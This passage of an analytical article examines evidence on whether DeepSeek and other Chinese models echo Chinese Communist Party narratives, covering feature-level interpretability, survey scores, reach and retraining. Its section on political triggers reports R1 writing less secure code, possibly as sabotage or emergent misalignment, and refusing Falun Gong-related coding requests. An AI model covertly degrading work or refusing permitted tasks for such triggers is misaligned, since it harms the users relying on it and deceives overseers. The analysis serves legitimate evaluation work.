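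Researchers have also looked inside the models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of two models into "features" and identifies which ones the models share. Features are patterns that often correspond to a concept. Without telling the tool what to look for, they found a feature for alignment with the CCP in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and in a small DeepSeek model. Censorship and pro-government answers increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it.

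The feature is an identifiable internal cause of the behavior, but it could have formed at either stage of training. The DeepSeek model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on R1-0528's output, so the feature may have come from Qwen. The same method found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. This gives some support to Hartford's complaint that CAISI should have tested for American bias, though it doesn't measure how often such bias appears in normal use.

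### Why the percentages can't be compared

Four of the studies tested the original R1 in Chinese, and their results range from 7% to nearly 100%.

| Study | Questions | What counts | R1's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Translations of prompts that R1 had censored in English | Stock pro-China answer or refusal | 99.6% |
| China Media Project | 50 China-sensitive questions | Any answer short of complete | 70% |
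| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics censored in China | No answer, or none of the topic's keywords | 13% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,200 general questions based on news | Any sign of state propaganda | 6.8% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of this range. A general question about corporate layoffs gives a model little opportunity to defend the party, whereas the R1dacted prompts had already led R1 to defend it in English. The definitions also differ. Huang and colleagues would count an answer full of party slogans as propaganda, but the same answer would pass Qiu and colleagues' test if it contained the right keywords.

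Refusal rates also vary with the questions asked. V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions but only 22.5% of those in *Model Audit*, many of which concerned countries other than China. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the *Model Audit* questions.

Ratios between models don't carry over from one test to another either. Random grading errors pull a ratio toward one, especially when the questions rarely elicit the party line. That may partly explain why R1 scored only 1.4 times as high as an American model on Huang and colleagues' general questions, while CAISI, which asked directly about Chinese politics, reported a ratio of four.

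## Whether the scores show a foreign influence risk

Party narratives in a model's answers are a foreign influence risk only if people get such answers in ordinary use, the answers change what they believe or decide, and the change serves a foreign state, whether or not anyone intended it. CAISI measured how the models answer. It has indirect evidence about how many people use them, and no evidence about how readers react.

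### Which models echo, and in which language

For English-speaking users, the size of the problem depends heavily on which DeepSeek model answers. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the R1 scores from CAISI's September report. Ticong reports the V3.1 scores.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 0.9% | 9.3% |
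| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | 5% | 12% |
| US models, lowest and highest scores | 1.4 to 3.6% | 1.4 to 3.6% |

The six DeepSeek scores average 11.5%. A quarter of that is 2.9%, which falls within the range of the US scores, so the "four times" headline probably compares averages over models and languages.

The models in that average differ widely. In English, the original R1 agreed with fewer talking points than any of the US models did. R1-0528 agreed with more than four times as many as the highest-scoring US model, a gap of about four standard errors by the same rough calculation as before, which is too large to attribute to chance. V3.1's small English gap could be chance.

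### How many people see these answers

CAISI uses downloads as its evidence of the models' reach. "The expanding use of these models may pose a risk", its report states, as quoted by Daily Security Review. Downloads rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025, to almost eleven times their starting level, but that level was probably low because R1 made DeepSeek famous only that month. Downloads also don't measure how many people use the models, since one copy can run a service for millions of people or sit unused on a researcher's disk.

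Comparisons between models are more informative. NIST reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month.

Other Chinese models have spread further since. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face, more than for any other family. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that political controls haven't kept Chinese models from competing abroad. DeepSeek may be an exception. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that DeepSeek's downloads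 fell from 171 million to 35 million.

None of these figures counts politically sensitive questions. A congressional investigation of Chinese models covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Few people ask about subjects such as Tiananmen Square when using a delivery app.

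The number of party narratives users see depends partly on how often they ask about subjects like those in CAISI's test. Suppose a shopping chatbot gives a million English answers a month, and one in a thousand touches on such a subject. If 5% of those thousand answers echoed a narrative, roughly in line with V3.1's English score, customers would see 50 of them. With an American model at 2.5%, they would see 25. Suppose a history tutoring chatbot also gives a million answers a month, but half are on such subjects. Its students would see 25,000 narratives at the 5% rate and 12,500 at the 2.5% rate. The first model echoes twice as many narratives as the second in both cases, but the students see 500 times as many as the shoppers.

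People can also be exposed to a model's bias indirectly. Reynolds and Jensen argue in *Hawkish AI?* that biases in open models will matter more as institutions and companies build on those models. An analyst who uses a model to summarize a dispute in the South China Sea could pass the model's slant on to readers who never used it.

### Whether the answers change minds

CAISI's test had no human readers, so it can't show whether anyone believed the answers. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency writes that researchers "have just begun" to investigate how far chatbots influence people's views and decisions, such as how they vote.

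To fill this gap, a researcher could randomly assign people to ask either a DeepSeek model or an American one about a topic such as Taiwan, and compare their views before the conversation, just afterwards and some weeks later. Participants would have to choose their own questions for at least part of the study. Otherwise it would measure the effect of answers people might never have sought.

Party narratives in a model's answers could persuade some readers and backfire with others. A reader who already knows about Tiananmen will probably notice boilerplate about "stability and social harmony" and may trust the model less. Someone who knows little about the South China Sea and asks a factual question has no such warning. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) argues that people who look only for censorship miss how Chinese propaganda works. The party's broader aim, which it calls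 "guiding public opinion", is to control the whole narrative as well as delete unwanted information. If that is right, the most effective answers might be ones that look complete and neutral, which a checklist of talking points would be worst at catching.

American officials worry mainly about a slow, cumulative effect. Cyril Gorlla, who runs the AI company CTGT and has been in touch with them, told Semafor that they fear large-scale use of Chinese models could eventually shape American society to fit Beijing's worldview. Even a good experiment on single conversations would provide little evidence about this effect, because it would build over years of use by many people.

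### Whom the effect would serve

A State Department spokesperson told CNBC in July 2026 that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. CAISI's scores can't show that DeepSeek's models were designed for this, because a model trained only to satisfy Chinese regulators could get the same scores.

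The evidence that Beijing wants the models to spread is stronger. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a November report with the House's China committee, notes that China's State Council ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described cheap exports as a way to bind foreign users to Chinese technology. This is evidence of a plan to gain market share and make foreign users dependent, which would give China leverage even if every model answered questions about Taiwan neutrally.

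Remler doesn't think intent is necessary. He argues that widespread use of the models spreads the party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Counting accidental effects is reasonable if the question is whether Americans are being misinformed. Intent matters more when officials call the influence "malign", which implies that somebody means harm.

Remler also describes deliberate influence operations. Leaked documents showed that GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, used a DeepSeek-powered system to profile people and run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But these operators tell the model what to write, so its CCP alignment score hardly matters. Chinese groups have also used ChatGPT for the same purpose. An open-weight model appeals to them mainly because its developer can't detect the misuse and cut them off.

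### Hartford's objection

Hartford's essay is mostly about espionage and only briefly addresses the narrative test. He argues that a model trained on Chinese data by a company subject to Chinese censorship law naturally reflects Chinese perspectives, and that this "is not a security vulnerability". On espionage, he stresses that CAISI reported no backdoors, spyware or data theft, and accuses it of conflating three situations: using DeepSeek's own app, which sends prompts to China; running the weights on one's own machine; and using a trusted company that hosts them.

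The difference between using DeepSeek's app and running a downloaded model matters for influence as well as privacy. DeepSeek could change its app's answers overnight, perhaps just before an election, or give different answers to different users. It can't do either with a copy someone has already downloaded, and the owner can test that copy at leisure. A local copy is therefore a poor tool for a targeted campaign, but CAISI counted such downloads as evidence that the risk was spreading.

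Yet a model can spread propaganda without a backdoor and without sending data to China. The narratives are in the weights, so cutting the connection to China doesn't remove them. Remler makes this point while conceding that local hosting keeps data out of China and prevents tampering through DeepSeek's servers. Using a trusted host doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Remler cites research in which DeepSeek's V3, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, still followed the party line on Taiwan and Tiananmen, although Amazon's hosted version of R1 behaved differently.

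Hartford's explanation from training data is also incomplete, because DeepSeek models built on the same base became much less open in Chinese after later training. His objection to the word "security" is stronger. His essay accepts that bias and censorship are legitimate concerns with any model, but treats them as engineering problems. A wrong answer about Xinjiang is a defect in a product that people use to learn about the world. Calling that defect a threat to national security requires evidence of reach and persuasion, and CAISI's report has little evidence of reach and none of persuasion.

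DeepSeek did not respond when Semafor asked for comment on its models' censorship in July 2026.

### Removing the behavior

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove the party line, which they can't do with a closed model. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. If one company retrains a model and shares the result, others can use that version to avoid the party line in the original.

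Some "uncensored" models have changed less. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes versions of R1 whose makers tried to remove only the trigger for withholding answers. When asked about Taiwan, an uncensored version still replied that the island had been part of China "since ancient times". A model that no longer refuses to answer may still repeat what it learned. Changing what it says requires training it on different answers, which someone has to choose.

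CTGT's experiment suggests that the behavior can also disappear without special effort. The company trained a new model for financial work on the output of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and AI models from four American companies judged the answers. V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

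Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models". But CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. The censorship may have carried over in Nvidia's Nemotron.

Retraining helps only if somebody does it. A business that wants a cheap customer-service model has little reason to retrain it to change its answers about Taiwan, and adapting it to handle refunds may not change those answers. The business's customers can't retrain the model and may not know which one they are using. The House committees note that developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. R1 1776 shows that a careful company can avoid the problem, but the original model's score is still the better guide for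 a company that uses the model without retraining it.

### Political triggers and insecure code

Political training might also affect people who never ask a political question. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes tests in which researchers asked R1 for code and added details irrelevant to the task, such as where the customer was based.

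R1 normally produced vulnerable code in about 19% of tests, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% relative to the normal rate. CrowdStrike's widely quoted figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is also relative to the normal rate.

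The researchers also had R1 build a website for a Uyghur community center. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that anyone could get into the site's administration panel because it didn't check who was logging in. The flaw disappeared when the researchers repeated the request for a neutral customer. Requests for football fan club sites, used as a comparison, produced fewer severe problems, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. R1 refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though it had planned a valid response in its written reasoning.

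In *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies raise the possibility of sabotage. They note that American and European models showed at most small declines with the same terms, and that R1's flaws appeared only after its reasoning had ended.

Another explanation, "emergent misalignment", fits CrowdStrike's findings at least as well. It occurs when training a model to behave a certain way in one area changes its behavior in unrelated ones. A model trained to treat Falun Gong or Uyghur activism as bad might do worse work whenever those words appear, without anyone intending it. The missing login check would also be an odd backdoor, since it lets everyone in and a routine test would find it. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes CrowdStrike's researchers cautioning that the triggers don't produce insecure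 code every time and that other models may have their own triggers.

Neither explanation makes this a case of influence over opinion. But the study suggests that a narrative test could miss some of the harm, because a Tibetan organization could get worse software from R1 without seeing a CCP talking point.

### What policymakers have done with the finding

Remler uses CAISI's narrative scores most directly, calling them the strongest evidence that Chinese models carry the party's ideology. He wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model, including a censorship test, within 72 hours of its release. He wants Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for this work. He also proposes that cloud companies test Chinese models for ideological bias before offering them.

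These proposals would produce much of the missing evidence. His claim that Chinese models become more aligned with the party "with each newer, better model" is weaker, because V3.1 scored well below the older R1-0528 in both languages.

Congress has made less use of the narrative finding than its prominence suggests. In April, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen, warning that American developers "may be unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls". They supported this warning with the Select Committee's own report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which came out five months before CAISI's, and cited CAISI only on jailbreaking. They also argued that Qwen brings "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese rules apply to it, but the CrowdStrike result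 they used was for DeepSeek's R1.

The foreword to the committees' November report warns that a company that adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". The report's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and sharing information about threats.

In a July 2026 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He cited insecure code, possible backdoors and dependence on a rival, and didn't mention narratives or propaganda (Cotton, 2026). CAISI's narrative scores add no support to these arguments, which would be just as strong if CAISI had found no difference in how the models discuss China.

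Senator Ted Budd had written to the White House a month earlier about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) praised the DeepSeek evaluation for exposing security vulnerabilities, again without mentioning narratives, and asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. The reported order doesn't readily explain why narrative scores are missing for DeepSeek V4 Pro, since NIST had published its evaluation of that model more than a month before the reports appeared.
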